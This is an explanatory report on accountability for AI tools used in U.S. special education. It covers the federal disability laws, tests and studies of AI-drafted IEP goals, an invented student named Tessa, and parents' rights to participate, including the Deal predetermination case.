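# Accountability for AI Tools Used with Students with Disabilities

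## The legal rights involved and the AI tools schools use

Public schools in the United States use artificial intelligence at most stages of special education, the teaching and support for students with disabilities. Teachers draft students' individual plans with chatbots. Software scores reading tests, monitors laptops, and turns speech into text or text into speech. King (2026), in *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI*, reports that over 7 million children are entitled to services under the main federal special education law, and links the interest in AI to a shortage of specialists to serve them.

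Students with disabilities have legal rights to a plan built for them, a valid evaluation, materials they can use, parental involvement in decisions and a way to challenge the school's decisions. Congress passed the three laws behind these rights in 1973, 1975 and 1990, decades before schools had language models (AI systems that generate text by predicting likely continuations of their input). None of the laws mentions AI, but the duties they place on schools and governments apply whatever software staff use.

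Accountability means that an identified party owes a duty to someone, must show how it met that duty, and faces a remedy if it did not. Suppose a chatbot leaves speech therapy out of a student's draft plan, nobody notices, and the student goes a year without it. The school district is accountable, and the chatbot is not, because the district owed the student the therapy. The district would have to use the plan and its service records to show what it provided, and a hearing officer could order it to make up the lost sessions.

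### Three federal laws

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the federal special education law, covers children who need special education because of a disability in one of its listed categories. It entitles each of them to a free appropriate public education (FAPE). Under IDEA, this means special education and related services that follow the child's individualized education program (IEP) and are provided at public expense and under public supervision. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that an IEP offering only trivial progress does not provide a FAPE.

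The U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.320 Definition of individualized education program* defines an individualized education program (IEP) as a written statement "developed, reviewed, and revised in a meeting". It must describe how the child is doing now and how the disability affects progress in the general curriculum, set measurable annual goals, list the services the school will provide, and explain how the school will measure progress. The people at the meeting are the IEP team: the parents, at least one general and one special education teacher, a district representative, someone who can interpret test results and, where appropriate, the student.

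Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act is a civil rights law that forbids disability discrimination in any program that receives federal money. It protects anyone with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, which is a wider group than IDEA covers. It also guarantees FAPE, but defines it differently, as regular or special education and related aids that meet the needs of students with disabilities as adequately as the school meets the needs of other students. A student with diabetes who needs glucose checks and snack breaks, but no special teaching, would typically have a Section 504 plan and no IEP.

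Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) extends the ban on discrimination to everything state and local governments do, with or without federal funding. For a public school it overlaps heavily with Section 504.

| | IDEA | Section 504 | ADA Title II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | States that accept IDEA funds, and their school districts | Schools and other programs that receive federal money | State and local governments, including public schools |
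| To whom | Children, generally aged 3 through 21, with a listed disability who need special education | People with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity | The same group as Section 504 |
| What the law requires | FAPE through an IEP, with evaluation and rights for parents | No disability discrimination; FAPE in public elementary and secondary schools | No disability discrimination in public services, programs and activities |
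| How a school shows compliance | Evaluation reports, the IEP, progress reports, notices to parents | Evaluation and placement records, usually a Section 504 plan | Evidence that students with disabilities had equal access |
| What can follow a breach | A state complaint, a due process hearing or a lawsuit; make-up services | A federal complaint, a hearing or a lawsuit | A federal complaint or a lawsuit |
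| Federal enforcer, by tradition | Education Department's special education office, which oversees the states | Education Department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) | Justice Department, with OCR for schools |

A student with an IEP has the protection of all three columns at once.

The last row is changing, although the statutes are not. In June 2026 the Trump administration announced that the Justice Department would take on civil rights enforcement in education and that the Department of Health and Human Services would oversee special education, according to ABC News' *Trump ramps up Education Department's dismantling with changes on special education* (2026). The Education Department keeps some tasks that the law assigns to it by name, such as final determinations in civil rights cases. The scope of the special education move is unclear. In July an official told advocates that the health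 department "is not taking over IDEA", according to NPR's *In private call, Education Dept. tried, but failed, to reassure disability advocates* (2026). In September Lord (2026) wrote in *Turmoil in federal special education agency hits at a bad time* that staff had reportedly begun moving to the health department and that the same official had quit. OCR has fewer staff and offices and longer waits, according to PBS News' *Civil rights enforcement cuts mean fewer staff, closed offices, longer waits* (2026).

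### One student's path

Tessa is an invented sixth-grader. She reads aloud haltingly, loses her place, and rarely finishes written work.

The process begins with a referral, in which a teacher or parent asks the district to find out whether Tessa has a disability. AI may already have played a part, because many schools use reading software that flags students who fall behind. Such a flag does not determine whether a student has a disability. One IDEA rule, reprinted by Parent Center Hub, is headed "Screening for instructional purposes is not evaluation". Tessa's mother can ask for an evaluation even if the software rated her daughter as fine, and a district that refuses must explain why in writing.

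If the district agrees to test Tessa, it must first get her mother's written consent. It then has 60 days, unless the state sets its own limit, to complete the evaluation, which is the set of assessments used to determine whether she has a qualifying disability and what she needs. During the evaluation, a program may listen to Tessa read and count her errors, or a model may compare her records with those of students the district has already identified as having disabilities. A psychologist may ask a chatbot to write up the results. A group of qualified professionals and the parent then decides whether Tessa is eligible. If the group had found a disability but no need for special teaching, she might have received a Section 504 plan instead.

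They find that Tessa has a specific learning disability in reading, along with attention difficulties, and the district then has 30 days to hold an IEP meeting. A teacher usually brings a draft of the plan, and AI may have written some or all of it. The draft is a proposal until the team has worked through it, however polished it is. Under the finished plan, Tessa gets four sessions a week with a reading specialist, extra time on tests and software that reads text aloud.

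She then begins receiving services. Her read-aloud software probably runs on AI, and the tutoring program she uses between sessions may too. Her science teacher might ask a chatbot to rewrite a worksheet to fit her accommodations, which are changes in how she learns or takes tests that don't alter what the school teaches or measures. The school also monitors her laptop, as it does everyone's.

Tessa's parents receive progress reports on the schedule in her IEP, often with report cards. AI can chart the data and draft the comments. The team meets at least once a year to review the plan, and the district reevaluates her at least every three years unless the district and her parents agree that this is unnecessary. By the first annual review, some tools may be using other tools' output. If the speech software misrecognized Tessa's words in September, the wrong score could set the baseline for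 her reading goal, make her growth look faster in the spring report than it was, and go into the prompt for next year's draft IEP.

### Five types of tool

Plan drafting tools produce text for IEPs and Section 504 plans. In *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*, Blad (2025) found that some individual teachers use consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, while some whole districts buy specialized products such as Magic School AI and Playground IEP. Some teachers build their own chatbots. One, trained on guidance from New York's education department, asks for the student's disability category, behaviors and strengths, then prompts the teacher for more. For years, IEP software has offered a cruder form of automation, drop-down menus of ready-made goals. Text from these menus is visibly generic, whereas a language model can write a sentence that sounds specific to Tessa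 but has no basis in her file, which is a harder mistake to spot.

Assessment and screening tools turn a student's performance or records into a score, a flag or a prediction. King describes oral reading tests that combine speech recognition with language processing, and machine learning used to find patterns in school data to help diagnose autism or learning disabilities. This category also includes adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the student's previous answers. The output may be a single number, but it may help decide whether a child gets services.

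Tutoring tools explain material, quiz students and give feedback, increasingly through open-ended conversation. They are an extra for most students, but for a student with an IEP they raise the question of whether the district is supplementing the teaching it promised or replacing it.

Assistive technology is a device or software that maintains or improves what a student with a disability can do, together with the services that support its use. The common AI examples are text-to-speech, dictation and automatic captions. Whether a product counts as assistive technology depends more on the student than on the product. A dictation program that is a convenience for Tessa's classmate is assistive technology for Tessa, and once her IEP lists it, the school has to provide it.

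Monitoring software tracks what students type, search for and open on a device, and alerts staff to certain words or patterns. Proctoring software flags test-takers' movements that might indicate cheating, sometimes using a camera to track their faces and eyes. Neither has an educational purpose specific to disability, so an IEP team may never discuss them. However, a student whose disability affects her speech, movement or gaze may trigger them more often.

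### How common the uses are

The most detailed national figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that advocates for civil rights in technology policy. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports on online surveys that CDT ran between June and August 2025 about the 2024-25 school year. CDT surveyed nationally representative samples of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 1,018 parents of students in those grades, and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. The figures on IEPs come from 275 licensed special education teachers.

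Of those 275, 57% had used AI to help with IEPs or Section 504 plans, up from 39% of 378 the year before. The share who used AI to write a plan in full rose from 8% to 15%, or about 41 people in the later sample. That figure doesn't show how carefully they checked the result before a parent saw it. Other uses were more common, with 31% using AI to look for trends in student progress to help set goals, 30% to summarize plans, 28% to choose accommodations and 21% to write only the narrative portion. Using AI to choose accommodations deserves as much attention as using it to write full plans, because that choice is part of the decision that the law gives to the team. A summary, by contrast, can be checked against the plan.

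Press accounts of the survey's main figure differ. K-12 Dive, a trade news site, rounded it to "nearly 60%". Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) reported the rise as 18%, but it was 18 percentage points, a relative increase of about 46%. The 61% figure that readers may see elsewhere is not among the survey's answers to this question.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If both years' samples were simple random ones, the rise could be anywhere from about 10 to 26 points because of sampling error alone. CDT also changed the question. In 2024 it asked teachers whether they had used "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" to help with IEPs. In 2025 it asked about AI in general, and about Section 504 plans as well as IEPs. Adding Section 504 plans seems to have made little difference, because CDT asked part of the 2025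 sample about IEPs only and got similar results. Asking about AI in general could have added teachers whose ordinary IEP software had gained an AI feature. This is plausible, since 24% of all teachers reported that AI had appeared automatically in an education tool they already used.

The survey also leaves out elementary schools, where many children have their first evaluation, and it is more than a year old. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) still relied on it in June 2026. Current use is likely higher. James Basham, a special education professor at the University of Kansas, told Disability Scoop in 2025 that he suspected the survey's figures were already too low. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, October 2026) reported on a district that had cut its preparation time by half.

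The survey is less precise about the other types of tool. Most teachers (89%) and students (87%) said their school monitors students' online activity, but only 50% of parents did. CDT's definition of monitoring does not require AI, so these figures are upper limits for AI monitoring. Students with an IEP or Section 504 plan were more likely than others to have had back-and-forth conversations with AI (73% versus 63%) and to have them at least weekly (50% versus 30%), but those conversations include companionship and advice as well as tutoring.

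Teacher training has not kept up. Laird and colleagues found that 48% of teachers had received any training on AI from their school or district, and 17% had received guidance on how to monitor and check AI systems. Human review requires a qualified person to examine an AI output, with the information, time and authority to change it. The lack of guidance weakens this review because districts that rely on teachers to catch a chatbot's mistakes have, in most cases, not taught them how.

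### The withdrawn federal examples

In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, its first document on AI, according to K-12 Dive. The document describes 21 hypothetical situations in which a complaint about AI would probably lead OCR to open an investigation. To open a case, OCR needs only allegations that, if true, could amount to a violation, and it decides afterwards whether one occurred. OCR notes in the document that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law".

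The department revised the text in January 2025 and has since formally rescinded it, leaving a copy online for historical purposes. The withdrawal did not change schools' legal duties because the document had created none. Section 504 and ADA Title II still apply to schools' use of software. But schools and families lost a public explanation of how the department would apply those laws to particular situations. When the document came out, Kristin Woelfel, a policy counsel at CDT, told K-12 Dive that it put school districts "on notice". Now that it has been rescinded, a district could more easily claim not to know how the laws apply to AI.

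Nine of the 21 examples involve disability, and they are still useful as hard cases. Two concern plan drafting, including one in which a school lets a chatbot write near-identical Section 504 plans for every student with diabetes. The two on assessment describe a timed adaptive test that underrates a boy with an attention disorder and a speech screening app that misses children who need help. One is about captions that garble engineering terms for a deaf university student. The other four are about monitoring or proctoring, including exam software that flags the eye movements of a student with a vision impairment as cheating. None deals with an AI tutor for a student with a disability, which is odd given how many of these students talk to chatbots.

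In most of the examples, the school does nothing about a complaint or staff skip a step that the student's plan requires, so they are weak evidence that using AI is itself a violation. In one, a teacher warns her principal that a program is drafting inappropriate IEPs for many Black students with disabilities. The principal replies that the software is just doing its job and that the school lacks the resources to review every plan. Neither IDEA nor Section 504 contains an exception for schools that lack the resources to review plans.

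## Individualization: can an AI-drafted plan fit one student?

An IEP is individualized when its contents follow from facts about one child. IDEA does not define "individualized" separately, but its list of required contents shows what the word involves, because each item depends on the one before. The plan starts from the child's present levels, a description of how she is doing now. The annual goals must meet the needs that result from her disability. The services must help her reach those goals, and the plan must state how often, how long and where she will get them. The team must also consider her strengths, her parents' concerns and her most recent evaluation. A plan whose goals have nothing to do with the present levels is not individualized, even if it has text under every required heading.

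### Two Supreme Court decisions

The Supreme Court has twice ruled on how much a plan must do for a child. *Board of Education v. Rowley* (1982) was about Amy Rowley, a deaf first-grader in New York State who was an excellent lip-reader. Her school offered a wireless hearing aid, an hour a day with a tutor and three hours a week of speech therapy. Her parents also wanted a sign-language interpreter in all her academic classes. Amy was doing better than the average child in her class, and the Court ruled the school did not have to provide the interpreter, because the law did not require schools to maximize each child's potential. The opinion required judges in later cases to decide whether the school had followed the law's procedures and whether the resulting plan was "reasonably calculated to enable the child to receive educational benefits."

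That left open how much benefit was enough, and some lower courts accepted very little. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), a boy with autism in Colorado had stopped making progress while his IEPs repeated much the same goals each year. His parents moved him to a private school, where he did much better, and asked the district to pay for it. The Court unanimously held that a school must offer a plan reasonably calculated to enable progress "appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". "An IEP is not a form document," Chief Justice Roberts wrote. He added that courts can expect school officials to offer "a cogent and responsive explanation" for their decisions.

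Neither decision requires a plan to be unique. Two students with the same needs can have identically worded goals, as long as the school can explain why the goal suits each of them.

### Personalized learning

"Personalized learning," a phrase software companies use freely, is easily confused with individualization. Michael Barbour, writing for the National Education Policy Center, describes it as tailoring instruction to individual students. The trade magazine Government Technology calls "personalized education" a buzzword with many possible meanings, including a device for every student, reading apps that adapt to progress, and individual feedback on essays. The *Rowley* opinion adds to the confusion by describing FAPE as "personalized instruction" with enough support for the child to benefit.

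An IEP differs from an adaptive app in what it requires of the school. A math app that offers an easier question after a wrong answer adjusts its content, but nobody has worked out why the student got the question wrong. She has no right to the app, and the school can cancel the subscription mid-year. If her IEP promises four half-hour math sessions a week, the school must provide them even when money is short.

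A personalized app can also undercut a student's individualized plan. Suppose Tessa, the invented student with a reading disability, uses a science app that lowers the reading level every time she stumbles. By winter she is reading third-grade science. The app has adapted to her scores as its makers intended, but she understands grade-level science well when someone reads it to her, and her IEP gives her read-aloud software so that she can keep up with it.

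### The argument that AI cannot individualize

CDT, the nonprofit behind the survey of teachers' AI use, set out its legal worries in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *From Personalized to Programmed* (2025). Ariana Aboulafia, who wrote it, put the central worry most strongly in NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026), where she called tools that work by recognizing patterns "inherently incompatible", at least to some degree, with writing a plan that the law says must fit one student. Laid out by premise, the argument runs as follows:

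1. The law requires a plan built from this child's needs.
2. A language model produces text that is typical of its input.
3. So a plan written by a language model is not individualized.

The legal premise is right, and *Endrew F.* directly supports it. The premise about language models is also roughly right, but the conclusion follows only if the input describes only a type of child. A model given "seventh grader with dyslexia" will write a plan typical of that group, but if it is given two pages on how Tessa reads, it will write a plan typical for a student who reads that way, which could be quite specific.

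A better version of the argument is that everything the model has about a particular child comes from the teacher's notes or other records it is given. Information theory has a formal result to this effect, the data-processing inequality, under which processing a message can lose information about its source but cannot add any. The draft can include general knowledge about dyslexia, some of which will help, and guesses about the student. But it can't reliably reflect that Tessa drops the endings of long words unless somebody typed that in or supplied her records. More capable models write better prose and make better guesses, but they have the same limit, whereas Tessa's teacher can learn more by listening to her read.

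CDT's written position is close to this, and milder than "inherently incompatible". According to Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns*, the group objected to tools that write whole IEPs from "very little student-specific information", and thought that using the results without significant editing would probably break IDEA's rules. CDT also said that a tool with proper training and testing for bias might recommend accommodations that suit a child's profile. This objection to careless use is much easier to defend than an objection to all AI drafting.

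### Three replies

Teachers who like these tools often give them a lot of information about the student. In Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs*, special education teacher Casey Celeste describes giving ChatGPT a student's reading level, recent test data, interests and frustrations, but not the student's name. Yuan and Hart Barnett (2026) teach the same practice in *Developing Quality IEP Goals in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, using a first-grader with autism as their example.

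Detailed input helps, but a model may not stick to it. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, gave models synthetic parent-teacher interviews and asked for goals, along with the parents' concerns in their own words. Only 25% of the "quotes" from a small model without special training matched the interview exactly. After training on 582 examples, 81% did, so training can keep a draft much closer to what a parent said. Chen and Ou measured how closely the output resembled notes that two special education teachers had corrected. They left the educational quality of the goals for later work, and no real families took part.

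Another reply is that IDEA sets standards for the plan and the process, whatever tool produced the first draft. This is correct, since neither of the *Rowley* questions concerns how the draft was written. State officials still disagree about whether educators should use AI for IEPs. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities* accepts AI help with evaluation reports and IEPs, provided that the school tells families and the IEP team makes the final decisions. Blad reported that Georgia's guidance advises educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs.

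But a drafting tool can damage the process. A teacher might ask for a goal first, accept it, and then write the present levels to match. The finished plan would look logical, even though the goal should have been based on the present levels. If Tessa's parents later ask why the goal is 80%, a court may expect a responsive explanation under *Endrew F.*, and "the software suggested it" is not one. A polished draft may also discourage parents from speaking up at the meeting.

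No court appears to have ruled on an AI-drafted IEP. Perry Zirkel, an emeritus professor who specializes in special education law, reported in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) that AI had first appeared in special education litigation that May. The issue was that the parents' side had cited cases that AI had made up.

People were writing generic IEPs long before ChatGPT, often with help from menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida, who has been reviewing 1,100 anonymized IEPs from before consumer AI, told Blad that she can often spot a cluster written by the same teacher because the language and objectives repeat. Zirkel told Disability Scoop that AI has many of the same advantages and drawbacks as other IEP software.

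This is a fair answer to anyone who compares AI drafts with the ideal IEP that a teacher with plenty of time would write. But it doesn't help a district defend a generic plan. People wrote Endrew's recycled goals, and a federal judge still ruled in 2018 that the district had denied him a FAPE.

### Georgetown's tests of two IEP generators

In 2025, a technology law group at Georgetown University tested how two of these tools, MagicSchool and Playground IEP, respond to very little information. The Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* reports the findings. The team typed short descriptions of students into the tools' public demos, then changed one detail at a time or ran the same description again.

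One pair of MagicSchool prompts described two students with autism in the same words except for gender, and neither prompt mentioned favorite subjects. The plan for the boy listed strengths in "technology and science", but the plan for the girl did not. When the lab asked Playground IEP for social science goals, the tool gave a female student a goal about the contributions of women in history and a non-binary student one about underrepresented groups, including LGBTQ+ people. It gave no such goal to a male student or to one whose gender the prompt left out. The tool seemed to avoid the words "male" and "female" even when the prompt included them, so someone had apparently tried to prevent differences based on gender. The lab thought that schools adopting plans like these might violate civil rights law.

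Repeating a prompt never produced the same plan twice. The lab described a 10-year-old Jewish student with ADHD to Playground IEP several times. One plan included a quiet space for prayer and time off for religious holidays. Another included a monthly cultural and religious discussion group where he would "explore Jewish traditions" to build his social skills. The lab had not said that he was observant or that he wanted either of these.

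The tools also added details that weren't in the prompts. MagicSchool's plans for students with autism included sensory problems, difficulty with transitions and trouble with social communication. When a prompt didn't include a grade level, Playground defaulted to fifth grade. It named one student Jordan and called another "hypothetical". A teacher would probably catch the invented name, but she might miss an invented difficulty that many autistic children do have, particularly if she has only just met the student.

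Most of the plans from both products defined success as 80%, whatever the skill. Human-written IEPs tend to do the same. Both tools also used more deficit-based language for mental health conditions than for physical or complex neurological ones.

The lab's findings are limited because it used demos and short prompts, while a district's paid version might require far more detail. The summary also gives striking examples but no rates. Playground's code page pointed to ChatGPT and Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. The lab's own results also weaken the gender comparison. If the same prompt gives a different plan every time, two plans that differ after a change of gender might have differed anyway. To separate the effect of gender from chance, the lab would need to run each version many times and compare the totals. The technology and science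 example is therefore weak evidence, but the women's history goal is harder to attribute to chance because it relates directly to the one word that changed.

I would also hesitate more than the lab to treat variation alone as proof of failure, since two good teachers would write different plans for the same child. The religious discussion group is a problem because nothing about the boy called for it.

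A teacher can check for this kind of padding in a few minutes. If she runs the same notes again and a detail changes, the notes did not determine it. If she runs another student's notes and a detail stays the same, it is probably a default, like the 80%.

The lab suggested that developers make these tools produce bulleted outlines instead of finished prose, so that a trained person has to think through and write up each suggestion. It's a good idea, although the tools would then save teachers less time.

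### Studies of AI-assisted goals

Researchers who studied the goals teachers write with ChatGPT got more encouraging results. According to NPR, research from the University of Virginia and the University of Central Florida shows that AI can help teachers write IEPs of equal or higher quality. The main comparison is a single 2025 paper by Danielle Waterfield of Virginia, Coleman of Central Florida and colleagues. They recruited 56 special educators in 22 states, who wrote goals from a student profile and then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same profile.

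The two sets of goals received similar ratings on six dimensions, including clarity, measurability and timeliness, with no statistically significant difference. Most of the teachers thought the AI goals were at least as good as a special education teacher's. Accounts differ on who rated the goals. Blad wrote that experienced special educators compared them, while Edutopia attributed the analysis to Waterfield's team.

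Finding no significant difference does not show that the goals were equally good. With 56 teachers each writing both kinds of goals, a simple paired test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. Still, the result makes a large drop in rated quality unlikely, at least for experienced teachers working from a written profile.

Less experienced teachers seem to gain more. In *Chatting with GPT*, Rakap (2024) randomly assigned 22 novice special education teachers to write goals with or without ChatGPT for children with autism. The ChatGPT group wrote significantly better goals in significantly less time. According to a literature review in NASET's journal, the benefit held whether or not the teachers had formal training in writing IEPs.

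*Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (Rakap and Balikci, 2024) describes a similar trial with 30 teachers. Both groups got written advice on goals, and the ChatGPT group also got a handout on using the chatbot. On a scale of 0 to 10, the ChatGPT group's scores ranged from 9.1 to 10 and the other group's from 5.5 to 9.2, according to Government Technology. The ranges barely overlap, so the effect was large. Teachers with ChatGPT also wrote a higher proportion of goals on communication, social skills, movement and self-care, while the others focused more on preacademic skills and behavior. ChatGPT may have helped teachers notice needs they had overlooked, or it may have supplied the usual list for autism, as MagicSchool did in the Georgetown tests.

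In a much smaller study, *Enhancing IEP Design in Inclusive Primary Settings Through ChatGPT* (Giaouri and Charisi, 2025), six teachers in northern Greece each taught a lesson to a real student with a diagnosed learning disability and wrote goals. The three teachers who used ChatGPT scored higher on short-term skill goals. The reported test statistic works out to a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large, but a result from three teachers in each group is weak evidence about other teachers. The ChatGPT group also produced 271 goals, compared with 97 in the other group, but more goals are not obviously better, because a student has limited time each week to work on them.

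The rating scale in these trials limits what they can show about individualization. Rakap's trial and the Greek study both used the Revised IEP/IFSP Goals and Objectives Rating Instrument, or R-GORI. In the Greek version, raters answer ten yes-or-no questions about each goal:

- two on whether the skill is useful in daily life
- three on whether it carries over to other settings, people and materials
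- two on whether adults can teach it in ordinary places such as a classroom or home
- three on whether someone can measure it

These criteria are sensible, but they don't measure whether a goal starts from the child's actual level or whether this child needs it. A school could paste one well-written goal into thirty IEPs and score 10 out of 10 each time. The raters judged the goals' writing and general usefulness, and the Virginia comparison was based on a profile, so nobody there could check a goal against a child in a classroom either.

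That helps explain why novices gain and experienced teachers mostly don't. Novices are still learning to write measurable, well-formed goals, and chatbots do this well. The skill matters because nobody can track progress toward a vague goal. But the studies don't show whether the goals fit the students.

### Time savings

Time is the main reason teachers give for using these tools, and most of the published figures are estimates.

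| Source | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rakap | Significantly less time writing goals | Randomized trial with 22 novice teachers |
| Giaouri and Charisi | No significant difference in time preparing lessons | Six teachers |
| Edutopia | Four to six hours per IEP, cut by more than half | One teacher's estimate |
| NPR | About 45 minutes for three or four goals before AI | One teacher's estimate, with no matching figure for afterwards |
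| Government Technology | Up to six weeks a school year | CDT's Aboulafia, on teachers who use AI weekly |
| Chen and Ou | Six to ten hours to draft an IEP, with a target of cutting drafting time by 30% | **Vendor figures**, from the description of a product by iTherapy |
| NASET | Three months cut to three days | Case study of administrators combining student data, not writing IEPs |

Only Rakap's result comes from a randomized trial that found a saving. The vendor's 30% is a goal for a product, not a result. The six-week figure probably comes from a 2025 Gallup survey in which teachers estimated their own time savings across all their work, of which IEPs are a small part.

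The time savings are still believable. A chatbot can produce a page of goals in seconds, and special education teachers badly need the time. Elizabeth Bettini of Boston University told Blad that they work about 10 hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and case management. The benefit to individualization depends on how much time a teacher still saves after checking the draft against the student's records, and on how she uses it. One specialist, Harkins-Brown, argued in Government Technology that if AI handles procedural compliance, the team has more time to make sure the document reflects what the child needs. That would be an excellent use of the time, but a district will not get this benefit if it responds by giving each teacher more students.

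### A reading goal for Tessa

Tessa is now in seventh grade, and her teacher asks a chatbot for a reading goal for a seventh grader with dyslexia. It might produce this:

> By the end of the school year, the student will read grade-level text with 80% accuracy in four out of five trials.

The goal's target of 80% accuracy would leave the student misreading one word in five, which is too many to follow most texts. The goal also leaves out what the student can do now, so nobody can tell how much progress it calls for. It would still look fine in a meeting because it has a deadline, a skill and a number.

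Suppose that Tessa's reading specialist has listened to her read several unfamiliar fifth-grade passages. In a minute, she typically attempts 92 words and reads 84 correctly, which is 91% accuracy. Most of her mistakes are on long words, and she correctly reads 9 of 30 unfamiliar words with three or more syllables from a list. When someone reads a seventh-grade passage to her, she answers nine out of ten questions about it. These numbers are invented, but present levels should contain this kind of detail.

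On fifth-grade text, Tessa already beats 80%. If the school tested her on those passages, it could report that she had met the generic goal in September, having taught her nothing. Goals that start from her baseline might read:

> By May, Tessa will correctly read at least 21 of 30 unfamiliar words of three or more syllables on three consecutive checks, up from 9.
>
> By May, Tessa will correctly read at least 110 words of an unfamiliar fifth-grade passage in a minute, with at least 96% accuracy, on three consecutive weekly checks, up from 84 words and 91%.

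The target for long words is only 70%, which is lower than the chatbot's default but much harder for Tessa to reach. To meet the fluency goal over 30 weeks of teaching, she must gain just under one word a minute each week. The team can debate whether that is ambitious enough, which they couldn't do with the generic goal. The baseline also helps the team choose services. Tessa needs a specialist to teach her how to break up long words, and read-aloud software for science and history, where her understanding is well ahead of her reading.

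A chatbot could have written both of these goals if the teacher had given it the specialist's results. It might even have calculated the weekly growth, but someone still had to sit with Tessa and count the words.

### Near-identical plans for students with diabetes

Section 504 plans raise the same problem. Number 16 of the withdrawn U.S. Department of Education examples describes a hypothetical district that lets schools write these plans with generative AI but has no policy on how to use it or review the results. One school generates plans for all its students with diabetes. Staff put the plans into effect without reviewing or changing them, and tell parents that AI tools make more effective choices than people. Parents complain that the plans look almost identical and that some don't match their children's needs. The district defers to the school and doesn't investigate further. The department's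 Office for Civil Rights wrote that it would have reason to investigate, because the school may not have designed the plans to meet the students' individual needs.

The parents' stronger complaint is that some plans are wrong for the child. A teenager who manages her own insulin pump does not need the supervision that a six-year-old on injections does, and a student who can't feel his blood sugar dropping may need checks that his classmates can skip. The similarity of the plans is the weakest part of the parents' case, because students with diabetes often need the same things: glucose checks, snacks, water, trips to the bathroom, and an adult who knows what to do in an emergency. A nurse who wrote twenty careful plans by hand would also repeat herself a lot.

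The school would have a good answer to the complaint about its twenty nearly identical plans if it had compared each draft with the student's medical orders and asked the parents. It skipped those steps, and would be in the same trouble if it had photocopied a paper template instead of using AI.

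## Parental participation: what must parents be told and asked?

If the students in the diabetes example had had IEPs, IDEA would also have given their parents rights of their own. Parents have a right to take part in the meetings where the team writes the plan, to give or refuse consent at certain points, and to receive information in a form they understand. A school can honor one of these rights and breach another, for instance by getting a mother's consent to test her son and then deciding his services before she arrives at the meeting. Section 504's rules on parents' involvement are much less extensive.

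### Participation, consent and understanding

Parents have the right to participate in every IEP meeting. Under the federal rules that Parent Center Hub reprints, the school must give parents enough notice to attend, agree on a time and place with them, and tell them what the meeting is for and who will be there. If neither parent can come, it must find another way to include them, such as a phone call. It can meet without them only if it cannot persuade them to attend, and it must keep a record of its attempts. The team must consider the parents' concerns, but the district can adopt a plan they dislike, and they can then challenge it.

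The U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.9 Consent* defines consent as a parent's voluntary written agreement, given after receiving "all information relevant to the activity" in her native language. The consent must describe the activity and list any records the school will release and who will receive them. The parent can withdraw consent at any time, but that does not undo what the school has already done.

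IDEA requires parental consent at only a few points. The Arizona Department of Education tells schools they don't need new consent for each year's IEP or when the IEP team expands a child's services.

| Decision | What federal law requires from the parent | If she refuses or doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | Written consent | The district may seek mediation or a hearing, or drop the evaluation |
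| First special education services | Written consent | The district cannot start services or use a hearing to override her |
| Reevaluation | Written consent | After a refusal, the district may seek a hearing; after silence, it may go ahead if it made reasonable efforts to get her consent |
| Review of existing data during an evaluation | Nothing | The district may go ahead |
| A test that every child takes | Nothing, unless all parents must consent | The district may go ahead |
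| Annual IEP or a new placement | A chance to take part in the decision | The district may go ahead, and she may contest the decision |
| Mid-year change to the IEP without a meeting | Agreement to skip the meeting | The team must meet to make the change |

Under the federal rules, a model could search Tessa's existing grades and test scores during an evaluation without separate consent from her mother, although privacy law limits where the school can send them. A reading app that screens the whole class doesn't need special education consent either. The school does need consent to give Tessa individually a speech-scoring test to help decide whether she has a disability. States can require consent in more situations than the federal rules do.

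The school must take "whatever action is necessary" to ensure that a parent understands the meeting, including providing an interpreter for a parent who is deaf or whose native language is not English. Because the rule is about understanding, it also protects an English-speaking parent who has never heard of "decoding multisyllabic words".

### Predetermination and the *Deal* case

Predetermination means deciding a student's plan or placement before the parents have a real chance to take part. A clear example is *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education*, which the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee decided in 2004. Wrightslaw's *Zachary Deal v. Hamilton Bd. of Ed* (2004) reprints the opinion.

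Zachary Deal was a young boy with autism in Tennessee. His parents paid for one-on-one applied behavior analysis at home, which relies on highly structured teaching and constant data collection. He made impressive progress, and they asked the district to fund 40 hours a week over the summer. The district refused, and the summer plan provided three 45-minute speech therapy sessions a week. Staff told the parents that "the powers that be" were not implementing such programs. One staff member said she wished people would pay their taxes so the district could provide them. A supervisor told the parents they could not ask questions at one of the meetings.

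An administrative law judge heard 27 days of testimony and found that the school district had predetermined Zachary's program. A federal district court disagreed, because his parents had attended every meeting and argued their case forcefully. The appeals court sided with the parents on this point. It held that their presence did not amount to participation, because nothing they said and no data they produced could have changed the school district's decision. The school district replied that the parents had helped write his goals and the description of his present levels, but it could not show that their opinions had counted when it chose his services.

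The court accepted that staff may form opinions and write reports before a meeting, provided they bring "suggestions and open minds, not a required course of action". They may also consider cost.

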